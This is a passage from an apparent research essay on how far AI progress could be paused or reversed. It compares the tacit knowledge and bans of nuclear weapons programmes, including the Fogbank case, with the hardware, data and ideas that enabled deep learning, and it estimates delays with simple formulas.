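| Country | Start of programme | First atomic bomb | Years taken | Further years to a hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
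| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 3 |
| Israel | about 1957 | about 1968 (no announced test) | about 11 | – |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | – |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 (no announced test) | 8 | – |

Every later atomic bomb programme took longer than the original. Even the Soviet one did, although Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for the Soviets at Los Alamos, had given it a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team's leader, Yuli Khariton, chose to copy that bomb because it seemed the safest option. He first asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. He later said his team still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

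Britain had even better information. More than twenty members of its team had worked at Los Alamos, and they compiled a manual from memory that they hoped would spare them most of the original labour. They could list the bomb's parts but often did not know how to make them. None of them knew, for example, how to make a crucible for molten plutonium. Their explosive charges shrank unevenly in the moulds, and they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. They also changed the design twice, so their bomb was not a copy. A 1944 plan had assumed that fewer than 400 people could run all of Britain's atomic research, including reactors. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of those staff worked on weapons.

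Pakistan reportedly received a complete Chinese design that had already worked in a test, and still needed several years to master the explosive system.

The table doesn't measure tacit knowledge alone. All these countries had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes large factories and a great deal of money. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in a CIA journal, lists other requirements that are just as easy to overlook, such as institutions able to manage a huge construction project. Few governments matched the urgency or resources of wartime America. A country with less of either would take longer even if it had every skill it needed.

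The second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, did not have the problem of obtaining materials, because it could draw on the national stock. It also had full access to documents from Los Alamos. It opened in September 1952, its first three tests went badly, and it had no success until March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately chosen new designs, so its failures are weak evidence of how hard it would have been to repeat an old one.

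Some of the evidence suggests otherwise. The first atomic bomb tests in the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India all seem to have worked, which would be surprising if the crucial skills existed only at Los Alamos. Three of the four countries that later built hydrogen bombs also got there from the atomic bomb at least two years faster than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge matters less for moving from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb.

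Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts that the US laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. Their work shows that able people can reconstruct the explicit part of a secret technology without help. But they did not have to build the bomb, and the Soviet and British teams lost most of their time at that stage.

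Iraq's experience suggests that modern equipment does not remove the need for skill either. From the mid-1970s its government bought vacuum furnaces, high-speed cameras, presses for shaping explosives and relevant computer programs. It had money and many trained scientists, yet it had no nuclear bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. An Israeli air raid in 1981 caused part of the delay by destroying Iraq's planned source of plutonium. Inspectors also blamed a shortage of skilled people. The Iraqis produced at least five designs, and the one they favoured was so unstable that a fire or a minor accident might have set it off.

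Knowing that a bomb was possible helped the Soviet Union. Before Hiroshima it had only a small project, and afterwards it gave the bomb the highest priority. The Soviet team could also concentrate on one material and one design, because the Americans had shown that both worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat this as a limit on their own thesis because, they argue, people who remember that nuclear weapons existed would be far more willing to pay for reinventing them.

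### Fogbank

The United States later lost some of its own nuclear know-how. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. The factory that made it closed, partly because the material is extremely hazardous. In *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*, Godsberg also attributes the loss to poor records of the original process and the retirement of scientists who had worked on it.

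In 2000 the government decided to make Fogbank again for a programme to extend the life of the W76 warhead. By then, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the responsible agency had lost almost all its institutional knowledge of the material. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* reports that engineers had a tentative process by March 2007, but its product failed the final tests. In September the agency made the problem a top priority, but its next effort also failed. Developing a workable process took another year and an extra $69 million, and the Navy received its first refurbished warhead seven months after that.

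One reason for the failures was that the old process depended on an impurity in one of its ingredients, and the original workers had not known this. Modern ingredients were cleaner, so a team that followed the old procedure faithfully got a different material. Interviewing retired workers would not have revealed the problem. A 2009 article from Los Alamos explained the impurity's role, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* also emphasizes it.

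Advocates of new warheads used Fogbank to argue that the country was losing its expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which opposes such weapons, replies that the agency only needed to give the job some priority. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly argues, drawing on a 2009 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, that poor planning mattered at least as much as a lack of trained people. The auditors did fault the agency for failing to manage one of the programme's highest risks.

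Both explanations can be true. The eight years from the decision to the working process include a long period in which officials did not treat Fogbank as urgent, so the technical problem alone might have taken two or three years. That is still slow for a rich government that had made the material before, still had the old warheads and knew what it wanted. Fogbank is also a single case, famous because it went wrong. Organisations presumably often restart old processes without trouble, but people rarely write about those cases.

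### Do bans hold?

Unlike the losses discussed so far, a ban has to hold against people who want the technology now. Barnett and his co-authors at Mechanize argue that governments can restrict a technology only if something else does the same job about as well and nearly as cheaply. They think a ban fails if the technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides.

Barnett and colleagues use nuclear technology as their main comparison. Regulators nearly ended construction of nuclear power stations in the United States, and households used electricity from coal, gas and dams instead. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and Barnett and colleagues point out that many countries acquired them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

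MacKenzie reaches very different conclusions about nuclear weapons but agrees that substitutes are important. In *Wasting Assets*, published in the London Review of Books, he writes that technologies most often disappear because they become obsolete. This supports half of the Mechanize claim, namely that people give things up easily when they have an alternative.

The other half is less secure. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for any ban, yet only about nine of nearly 200 countries have them. Many of the others have reactors, engineers and dangerous neighbours. Iraq tried for some fifteen years and failed, and South Africa built bombs and then dismantled them. Some governments had security guarantees from a nuclear power, which a determinist could call a substitute for the bomb. But if an alliance counts as a substitute, it is hard to name a technology that has none, and the rule no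 longer predicts much.

Encryption fits the claim better. In the 1990s the American government classified strong encryption software as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted a chip that would have let officials read encrypted messages. Barnett and colleagues say these efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Anybody with a computer could copy an encryption program, whereas a nuclear programme needs large factories that satellites can see.

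They also cite older restrictions that failed. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press without stopping Protestantism, and Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but people smuggled the designs abroad.

All these restrictions came after the technology existed. Governments tried to keep it from spreading or to control its use, and they failed to varying degrees. A ban on building AGI would come before the invention, when nobody has a working example to copy or proof that it can work. There is much less historical evidence about that situation. The record also has a gap, because if a ban stopped a powerful technology early enough, nobody would learn how large an advantage the technology would have given, and the ban would not appear on any list of successful bans.

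Human cloning comes closest to such a case. Barnett and colleagues accept that the world has refrained from it and call it an apparent counterexample. They reply, fairly, that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country a competitive advantage, and that it became feasible only about a generation ago. Few people have had a strong enough desire to clone humans to test the ban, so cloning cannot show that a ban would hold against companies and governments that expect large profits or military power from AGI.

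But a generation is a long delay. A restriction that postponed AGI by 25 years would be a great success if the aim were to gain time, even though it would not prevent AGI forever. Encryption and nuclear weapons suggest that the delay is shorter when a technology is easier to copy. It was about five years for encryption software, which anybody could copy, and decades for nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large factories, at least in the countries that outsiders tried hardest to stop.

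Whether AGI would give a quick, overwhelming advantage also depends on its cost. It would do work that people already do, so human workers are a substitute for it, as coal is for uranium. Barnett and colleagues answer that a company can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms but cannot multiply its staff in the same way. This argument is strong if AGI is cheap to run. If the first versions cost more than the people they replace, the pressure to break a ban would be weaker at first, though governments might still want AGI for military reasons.

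### What machine learning could lose

Nuclear history is a poor guide to AI in one important respect. MacKenzie and Spinardi remark that copying a program is much easier than writing one, whereas nobody can copy a skill without long personal contact. People who receive a bomb design must still shape the metal, but the file that describes a program is also the finished product. Anyone with suitable computers can therefore run a surviving trained model without knowing how to train one.

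Exact copying also protects against the problem that ruined the first attempts at Fogbank. If a training program works because of an accidental setting that nobody noticed, every copy contains that setting too, so engineers can repeat the procedure and look for the reason later. Copying the program would still not preserve some accidents, such as the quirks of particular chips or of a dataset that the company has since deleted.

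A research pause would therefore destroy very little explicit knowledge. Papers, code and models would remain on thousands of computers, and a government that tried to recall them would have the same difficulty as the officials who tried to contain encryption. Training a new frontier model requires a large data centre, which is more like a uranium plant than a file, so it is easier to control.

Skill is more vulnerable. People who train large models must judge which small experiments will still work at a larger scale, and what to do when a long training run starts to go wrong. Papers rarely explain these decisions fully. If a pause scattered the teams that make them, Waldinger's results suggest that the damage could last longer than the damage from losing some buildings. Even so, a pause of a year or two is much shorter than the two generations in MacKenzie and Spinardi's example. Most of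 the researchers would still be of working age and able to teach, although a narrow skill that only a few people have could disappear sooner.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that making disarmament hard to reverse requires taking apart a whole system, including its materials, skills, institutions and the shared ideas that justify it. The same reasoning applies to a long research pause. If universities stopped teaching machine learning and investors lost interest, lifting the pause would not be enough to restart the field. A hardware overhang might still help researchers catch up.

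Lost skills should be easier to recover in machine learning than in bomb design. Nuclear designers could run only a few expensive tests, each of which destroyed the device, and they could not take measurements inside the bomb where they most needed them. A machine-learning researcher can run a small experiment in an afternoon, record every number inside the model and repeat the experiment with one change. Large training runs are slower and cost far more, so the skills that researchers can learn only from those runs would return last.

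Copying would not protect knowledge from erasure, because erasure deletes the files along with the skills. The Soviet and British bomb programmes are therefore optimistic comparisons for how quickly researchers could recover, since both had a description of a working bomb and knew that it had exploded. After a strict erasure, researchers would have neither advantage. They would be closer to the physicists of the 1930s, before anybody had shown that a chain reaction was possible, except that they would already have the computers, which are the equivalent of the reactors.

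## Which earlier technologies made modern AI possible, and how many would have to be undone?

Most of machine learning's inputs came from outside the field. Losing one of them would have delayed AI only if no substitute could have been ready in time.

### Graphics chips

A computer drawing a moving scene has to calculate the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, and it can calculate each pixel separately. A GPU therefore has many small calculating units that run at the same time. This design also suits the large matrix multiplications in neural networks. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a few powerful cores that are better at long sequences of varied instructions.

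Video-game players paid for GPUs long before AI researchers bought many of them. A few researchers used them for neural networks in the mid-2000s, but they had to write their calculations as instructions for drawing images. In 2007 Nvidia, a GPU maker, released CUDA, a tool for writing other kinds of programs for its chips. Nvidia hoped to sell chips to scientists and engineers, since there was little demand for them for neural networks. Its software library for neural networks, cuDNN, didn't come out until 2014, according to a blogger who signs as Brian.

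Research funding had failed to produce anything similar. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes several parallel computers and neural-network chips from the 1980s and 1990s that did not last. One was the Connection Machine of 1985, whose maker went bankrupt after the US military's research agency stopped funding it. A new chip takes two or three years to develop and typically costs $30–80 million, and without a consumer market there were too few buyers to cover such costs.

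Nvidia would have been easier to replace than GPUs. AMD also sold them, and Intel was developing one, although it had delayed the project several times. Gokhale, Jin and colleagues (2014) built a neural-network processor from programmable logic, chips whose circuits the buyer can rearrange.

Chip makers also had a reason besides games to build parallel hardware. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, noted that single processor cores had begun to hit a power limit, so manufacturers were adding cores instead of making each one faster. Without video games, highly parallel chips would probably still have appeared, but later and at a higher price.

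### Search, advertising and Google's tensor chip

Google needed large data centres to copy and index the web, and paid for them with advertising revenue. Its researchers could then use the machines for other work. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2012), Ranzato, Monga and colleagues trained a neural network on 10 million images from the internet. They used 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores for three days, which few universities could have done.

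Cheap spare computing capacity also gave Google little reason to buy special chips. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the company discussed GPUs, programmable logic and custom chips as early as 2006, but decided that the few programs that would benefit could run almost for free on idle machines.

In 2013, Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need to double its data centres to run the neural networks that recognised their speech. Google therefore started an urgent project to build its own chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and had it working in data centres 15 months later. The first TPU could only run models that were already trained, so Google bought ordinary GPUs for training.

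Jouppi and colleagues found that the TPU ran Google's models 15 to 30 times faster, on average, than the CPU and GPU Google was then using. They were describing their own chip, and they left out some newer Nvidia GPUs because these lacked the error protection Google required. The GPU was only slightly faster than the CPU at this work, because GPUs are most efficient with large batches of requests and users would not wait for a batch to fill. But even if the comparison overstates the TPU's advantage, the project shows that a rich company with a clear commercial need could produce a replacement for existing hardware in little more than a year.

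Other companies could have supplied the data centres and money. Microsoft had money from software and Amazon from retail, and both ran large computing businesses. Governments owned supercomputers but might have been slower to lend them to researchers pursuing an unfashionable idea.

The web's text would have been much harder to replace. Millions of people wrote it for their own reasons, and the nonprofit Common Crawl has collected and given away copies of web pages since the late 2000s. OpenAI took much of the training text for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, from that collection. Scanned books and newspapers could have replaced some of the web text, but they contain less text, cover fewer subjects, and using them often requires a publisher's permission.

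### Smartphones

Hooker cites an estimate that a chip factory cost about $7 billion in 2017. Only products that sell in enormous numbers can repay such an investment, and smartphones became the most important of these after Apple launched the iPhone in 2007. Phones often used a new manufacturing process before AI chips did. For example, Apple sold phones with "7-nanometre" chips in 2018 (the number labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller is newer), and Nvidia released the A100, a data-centre GPU of the same generation, in 2020. By then, phone sales had helped pay for the factories and given manufacturers experience running them.

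Without phones, sales of personal computers, game consoles and servers would still have paid for new chip factories, but probably more slowly. A delay of one manufacturing generation would have done little harm to AI in the mid-2010s, when a better design improved performance far more than a newer process. The first TPU, made on a 28-nanometre process, easily outperformed the Intel CPU made on a newer 22-nanometre process. The most advanced AI chips now need nearly the newest processes, but AI companies have become large enough customers to help pay for them.

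Phones also contributed because people talk to them. In *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs*, Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao of Google tested their methods on spoken searches and messages from mobile users. Voice search on phones made neural networks commercially useful and led to the forecast that prompted Google to build the TPU.

### Labelled pictures and free software

ImageNet differs from the other inputs because its creators intended it for AI. A group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published it in 2009. They gathered pictures through web search engines and paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to check what each picture showed. The project needed only a university research budget because other people had already put the pictures online and built the search engines and the marketplace.

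ImageNet became the basis of a yearly contest, and in 2012 a neural network later known as AlexNet won by a wide margin. Error rates in the contest fell from 26% to 3.5% in the years after 2011, according to Jouppi and colleagues. These results persuaded many researchers to switch to neural networks.

Unlabelled pictures were a poor replacement for labelled ones. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained a network on 10 million unlabelled YouTube thumbnails, then tested whether any single unit responded to particular objects. The best unit for faces distinguished them from other pictures 88% of the time, compared with 65% for guessing, and the best unit for cats was right 73% of the time. A network six times larger did slightly worse.

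Without ImageNet, results in speech recognition would probably have persuaded people that neural networks worked. Jouppi and colleagues report that neural networks cut speech recognition errors by 30%, the largest improvement in 20 years. This did not depend on ImageNet. Modern language models don't need labelled pictures either, since they are first trained to predict text. Many researchers might have changed their minds a few years later than they did, but language models could still have been developed.

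Free software made neural networks easier to build. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers used the programming languages Lisp and Prolog, which suit logical rules but make neural networks awkward to write. The first convenient alternatives, according to Hooker, included Matlab, a commercial program whose neural-network tools date from 1992, and Torch, a free library from 2002. Google released its own library, TensorFlow, for free in 2015, partly because the company benefits when outside engineers know its tools. With such a library, a model that served Google's users could need as few as 100 lines of code.

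Researchers without these libraries could write everything themselves. Coates and colleagues wrote their system in C++, a general-purpose language, and connected their machines with free message-passing software from scientific computing. They found it difficult to make the code fast, but succeeded. Losing the libraries would have slowed every project and kept out people with less programming skill, but it would not have made any particular result impossible.

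### The latest input sets the date

The mathematician Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in the 1830s but never built it, partly because he could not make the parts precisely enough. Hooker points out that suitable components became available only in the Second World War, when engineers reused vacuum tubes from radio and radar. By then nobody was continuing Babbage's work, so others had to rediscover his main ideas. Computers would presumably have arrived at about the same time if he had never lived, because the parts they needed were not available until a century after his design.

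This example follows a general rule. A technology that needs several inputs cannot arrive before the last of them does, and each input becomes available when the earliest workable version of it appears. In symbols, the earliest possible date is

T = max over i of (min over j of t_ij)

where t_ij is the date on which the j-th way of supplying input i becomes good enough. Suppose that we remove the version people actually used, and the next-best version becomes good enough at date s. Then

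delay = max(0, s − T)

AlexNet is an example. Researchers had combined its type of network with its training method by 1989. ImageNet appeared in 2009, and the two gaming graphics cards used to train AlexNet went on sale in late 2010. So T is 2010, and researchers took about two more years to combine these inputs. The table shows cases where some of the inputs are missing or arrive later. The replacement for GPUs is the TPU Google announced in 2017, which could train models as well as run them. The other replacement dates are invented.

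| Change | Date of replacement | Earliest possible date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2010 | – |
| Training method arrives 16 years later | 2005 | 2010 | None |
| No ImageNet | 2014 | 2014 | 4 years |
| No GPUs | 2017 | 2017 | 7 years |
| No ImageNet and no GPUs | 2014 and 2017 | 2017 | 7 years |

Postponing the training method by 16 years would not have delayed AlexNet, because the method would still have arrived before the chips. Removing both ImageNet and GPUs would have delayed AlexNet by seven years, not eleven, because people could have worked on both replacements at once. The rule also limits how much a single improvement can help. If fast GPUs had existed in 1995, AlexNet still could not have been trained until 2009, when ImageNet's images became available.

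The replacement dates are the weak part of the calculation because they come from a world in which GPUs existed. Without GPUs, companies would have had more reason to design a training chip before 2017. But neural networks might have recognised speech less well, in which case Google would not have made its forecast and might not have built a TPU.

A delay of decades requires removing an input and all its replacements. For GPUs, that means also removing rival GPUs, programmable logic, custom chips and large groups of ordinary processors, which is most of parallel computing. Losing the semiconductor industry or the web would do much more damage than any other loss on this list, with effects far beyond machine learning. Without the semiconductor industry there would be no GPUs, phones or data centres, and without the web there would be far less text and no search business.

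### How many years of progress was a GPU worth?

The rule treats each input as either present or absent, but people can often make up for slow chips by buying more of them. We can see how much this matters by converting the advantage of GPUs into years of ordinary hardware progress.

Raina and colleagues timed an Nvidia GTX 280, a gaming GPU from 2008, and a dual-core CPU as each trained a simple type of neural network on a million examples. The GPU was 13 times faster for the smallest network and 73 times faster for the largest, which had 45 million parameters and took 29 minutes to train instead of nearly 35 hours. The GPU was only about 10 times faster for networks in which each unit looked at one patch of a picture, because these involve many small multiplications instead of a few large ones.

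If a chip is S times faster than a CPU, and CPUs double in speed every d years, then CPUs catch up with that chip after

years = d × log2(S)

Hooker's history suggests two values for d, the doubling time in years. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, gives d = 2. Processor performance grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, or one doubling every three years, which gives d = 3.

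S is harder to agree on. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) tested the same GPU against a quad-core Intel CPU on 14 kinds of calculation. With programs carefully tuned for both chips, the GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average. The researchers worked for Intel, which had an interest in defending CPUs. The hardware blogger mrb objected that they had compared a recent CPU with a two-year-old GPU that was two generations behind.

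Nvidia answered that most developers cannot easily get good performance from multi-core CPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel: GPUs Only 14x Faster Than CPUs*. This is a fair point about typical researchers, few of whom were experts in tuning. Vanhoucke and colleagues, who were experts, made a speech-recognition network run about ten times faster on a CPU than it did with simple code. Their fastest version that calculated the whole network took 0.36 seconds to process one second of speech. A GPU took 0.02 seconds with large batches, so it was still 18 times faster.

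Spending more reduces these figures. If researchers buy B times as many CPUs and lose nothing by dividing the work among them, S in the formula becomes S/B. The last column of the table assumes they spend ten times as much.

| Measurement | GPU speed-up | Years for CPUs to catch up | Years with ten times the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network, Raina and colleagues | 73 | 12–19 | 6–9 |
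| Speech network, Vanhoucke and colleagues | 18 | 8–13 | 2–3 |
| Picture patches, Raina and colleagues | 10 | 7–10 | 0 |
| Average of 14 tasks, Lee and colleagues | 2.5 | 3–4 | 0 |

Google's 2012 network is an example of such spending. Google trained it on 1,000 machines. Coates and colleagues later trained a network of about the same size in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each. Google had used about 333 times as many machines, which is equivalent to 17 to 25 years of hardware progress under the formula. But Google finished its network about a year before the GPU version appeared, so the lack of GPUs did not delay this result.

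The factor of 333 exaggerates the advantage of GPUs, because Coates and colleagues also had newer chips, specially written code and very fast connections between their machines. Still, the example shows that we can't infer much about delay from a speed-up unless we also know how much people were willing to spend.

Google could pay for one large demonstration on 1,000 machines, but researchers make progress through many small trials, and most had no access to that much hardware. GPUs let university groups run experiments that otherwise required a rich company's budget. Without GPUs, fewer people would have tried neural networks, and fewer investors would have seen a reason to fund more research.

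Compensating for less efficient hardware by spending more would be much harder today. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably owned over $15 billion worth of compute. By that estimate, replacing it would cost over $150 billion with hardware ten times less efficient, and over a trillion dollars with hardware 73 times less efficient. Removing GPUs in 2012 would therefore have caused a much smaller delay than removing all comparable chips now.

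CPUs might also have taken longer to catch up than the table suggests. Dally, who worked at Nvidia, said in the 2015 tutorial *High-Performance Hardware for Machine Learning* that Moore's law was no longer providing more computing power. Brian argues that most of the hardware gains in machine learning came from arranging chips for parallel work rather than from adding more transistors. If they are right, the doubling rates of 1980–2010 would probably not have continued without parallel chips.

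### When was there enough computing power for GPT-4?

Barnett and colleagues similarly compare dates to argue that inventions follow soon after their prerequisites become available. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model as good as GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so if this estimate is right, the necessary chips existed for only about two years before someone used them to train such a model.

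They publish no calculation, so "available" could mean either that one company could have bought enough chips or that enough existed worldwide. The gap is also short partly because of the example they chose. AI companies plan their largest training runs around the chips they can get, so a record-breaking model will nearly always appear soon after there is enough computing power to train it.

The estimate also assumes the methods of 2022. If methods improve by 3.5 times a year, the rate used earlier for algorithmic progress, two more years of research cut the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of about 12. With those later methods, someone could have trained an equally good model on chips from well before 2020. So the dates do not show that chips were the last input to arrive, because better methods could also have made the model possible earlier.

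The estimate is good evidence that companies did not leave the methods and chips unused for decades once they were available, as people had with Babbage's design. It provides no evidence that the methods would have appeared on schedule if researchers had stopped working on them. The supply of chips also depended partly on research, since by 2020 Nvidia was selling many of its data-centre GPUs to people who wanted them for machine learning.

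### The hardware lottery

The list of inputs so far is based on the assumption that AI had to consist of large neural networks, which Hooker questions. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the history of neural networks. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's numbers, in the 1960s and reinvented it twice by the late 1980s. But most of the field didn't take neural networks seriously until three decades after the main components were in place. Hooker blames this mainly on CPUs, which waste time moving data to and from memory when they multiply large matrices. Meanwhile, researchers favoured symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as logical rules and was easy to program in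 Lisp. She thinks neural networks recovered by luck, when researchers found a new use for chips designed for video games.

This fits the latest-input rule, since hardware arrived late. But those decades also lacked data. There was no ImageNet and very little text online, so faster chips in 1990 would have helped much more with some problems, such as reading handwritten digits, than with others. "Fluke" is also a little strong. It was an accident that video game sales funded the chips, but the power limit was pushing manufacturers towards parallel designs anyway.

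Hooker's argument is stronger for ideas that are losing now. Capsule networks are an alternative design for recognising images, intended to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which are optimised for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that chips optimised for transformers, the networks behind most language models, may lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which might prove better in the long run.

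No one knows whether either alternative would have done better on chips that suited it. Hooker accepts that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and that there are few cases to study. The hardware lottery could even have kept researchers from a faster route to AGI, in which case the success of GPUs has delayed it. Or several routes may work about equally well, in which case different chips would have changed the form of AI more than its date.

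Researchers can influence which chips get built. According to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), they can write software for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it. The TPU is an example of this influence, since Google designed it for neural networks it already wanted to use.

However, that influence comes late. Hooker notes that a new chip is economically viable only if its use lasts more than three years, so manufacturers prefer methods that have already succeeded commercially. A new method usually has to succeed first on chips that suit competing methods. Neural networks succeeded on hardware made for games, and anything that replaces them may have to succeed on hardware built for neural networks.

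The same bias would affect research after a knowledge erasure. Even if researchers learned nothing from examining the surviving chips, they would find that methods based on matrix multiplication ran far faster on them than other methods did, and would have a strong reason to try those first.

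## Did the main ideas of deep learning depend on particular people?

Chips and data limited how early deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, could succeed, but somebody still had to find the methods. As with telephones and light bulbs, we can roughly test whether a method depended on particular people by checking whether others found it independently, and how much later.

When a second group has read the first group's paper or seen its product, the time between their results shows only how long imitation takes. The second group might have needed much longer to find the idea on its own.

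### Backpropagation

To train a neural network, a researcher needs to know how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The obvious way is to alter one weight, run the network again and compare, which takes a million runs for a million weights. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. If a weight w affects a middle unit h, and h affects the output y, then

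dE/dw = dE/dy × dy/dh × dh/dw

where E is the error. Many weights share some of these factors, so the computer calculates each factor once and reuses it. One backward pass covers every weight and costs about as much as running the network forwards.

Automatic differentiation, the family of techniques that includes backpropagation, is "perhaps one of the most rediscovered ideas in the scientific literature", according to *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019). The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces the essence of the method to a principle of control theory from the late 1950s. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis, which did not mention neural networks, with the first explicit and efficient version. Paul Werbos developed a similar method in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard and, according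 to Schmidhuber, first described its use for neural networks in 1981.

Several people then found backpropagation almost at once. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France published similar methods in 1985, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the famous version in 1986. Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* and concluded that the three efforts were apparently independent. But Werbos believed that his earlier idea had reached Rumelhart's circle by word of mouth, and he noted that an official who had reviewed his 1981 paper later helped to fund the group. Rumelhart replied that he had never heard of Werbos until well after his own work came out, and Olazaran could not determine which account was right.

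Sixteen years passed between Linnainmaa's thesis and the 1986 paper that made backpropagation popular, so a good idea can go unused for a long time. But two other people had published the method by 1985, so it would have been available even if Rumelhart's group had never existed. Hinton later confirmed that many people had invented it before him. Without the group, the field might have lacked persuasive evidence for a while, because the 1986 paper showed by experiment that the middle layers learned useful features by themselves. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) attributes the paper's success to its use in psychology more than to the algorithm.

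### Image networks on graphics chips

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, so it can recognise an object wherever the object appears. Kunihiko Fukushima built a forerunner in Japan around 1980, and LeCun trained such networks with backpropagation in 1989.

Researchers at Microsoft ran convolutional networks on a GPU in 2006 and gained a modest speedup. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's Swiss laboratory used much faster GPU code to win a traffic-sign recognition contest, making fewer errors than the human volunteers. AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton in Toronto, won the ImageNet contest about 14 months later.

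The AlexNet and Swiss groups were not fully independent, because the AlexNet paper cites Cireşan's work. But Krizhevsky had been writing GPU code for image networks since about 2010, so he did not get the basic idea from the Swiss result. Without AlexNet, the Swiss group or someone else would probably have produced a similarly striking result within a year or two. ImageNet was a harder and better-known test than traffic-sign recognition, though, so a win on another test might have persuaded fewer researchers.

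### Attention and the transformer

Around 2014 researchers were trying out translation programs based on recurrent networks. These read a sentence one word at a time and compressed it into a fixed-size memory. Long sentences overloaded that memory. Attention lets the network look back at every word. It gives each word j a score s for its relevance to the current position i, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

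a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The network then takes an average of what it has stored about the words, using these weights.

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published an attention mechanism for translation in September 2014. In October, groups at Facebook and at Google's DeepMind published networks that looked up items in a memory in a similar way. Two months is too short to copy a design and test it, so this is one of the field's clearest cases of independent discovery.

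In June 2017 eight researchers at Google removed the recurrent part and built a network mainly from attention, called the transformer. It suits GPUs because it processes all the words of a training text at once. A month earlier Facebook had published a translation system that also dropped recurrence, but it relied on convolutions, with attention as an addition. Both groups were following the published work on attention. They removed recurrence independently, but only the Google group produced the particular design that won.

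In 2021, Schmidhuber and two colleagues showed that a network he had described in 1991 was mathematically equivalent to a simplified form of attention. He has an obvious interest in claiming an earlier origin, but the mathematics is correct. As with the light bulb, whether the invention is 26 years older depends on whether an early version that nobody used at scale counts.

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, is good evidence that the transformer is not the only design that works. It keeps a running memory instead of comparing every pair of words. Gu and Dao reported that it matched transformers twice its size on language, in tests of models with up to about three billion parameters. But they published it six years after the transformer and could measure it against the transformer's known performance, so it is weak evidence about how soon anyone would have found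 an alternative if the transformer had not been invented.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, its data or its training compute grows. Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published such laws in December 2017. They found that error followed a power law in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published more detailed laws for language models. Their law for training compute C was roughly

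loss = (k / C)^0.05

with k a constant. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%.

Kaplan's paper cites Hestness's, so the two years between them are not a gap between independent discoveries. The groups were also linked through Amodei, one of Kaplan's co-authors, who had worked on speech recognition at Baidu and has said that he first noticed the effect of scale there. Still, the effect was hard to miss. Researchers at Bell Labs had fitted similar curves to small networks in the early 1990s, and anyone who trained models of several sizes could plot the results. OpenAI's contribution was its willingness to spend heavily based on the observation, which depends more on a company's willingness to take risks than on an idea.

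In 2022 DeepMind showed that Kaplan's formulas were mistaken and led developers to make their models too large and train them on too little data. So the finding that a scaling law exists held up, but its exact form needed correcting even though strong teams were working on it.

### Training models to reason

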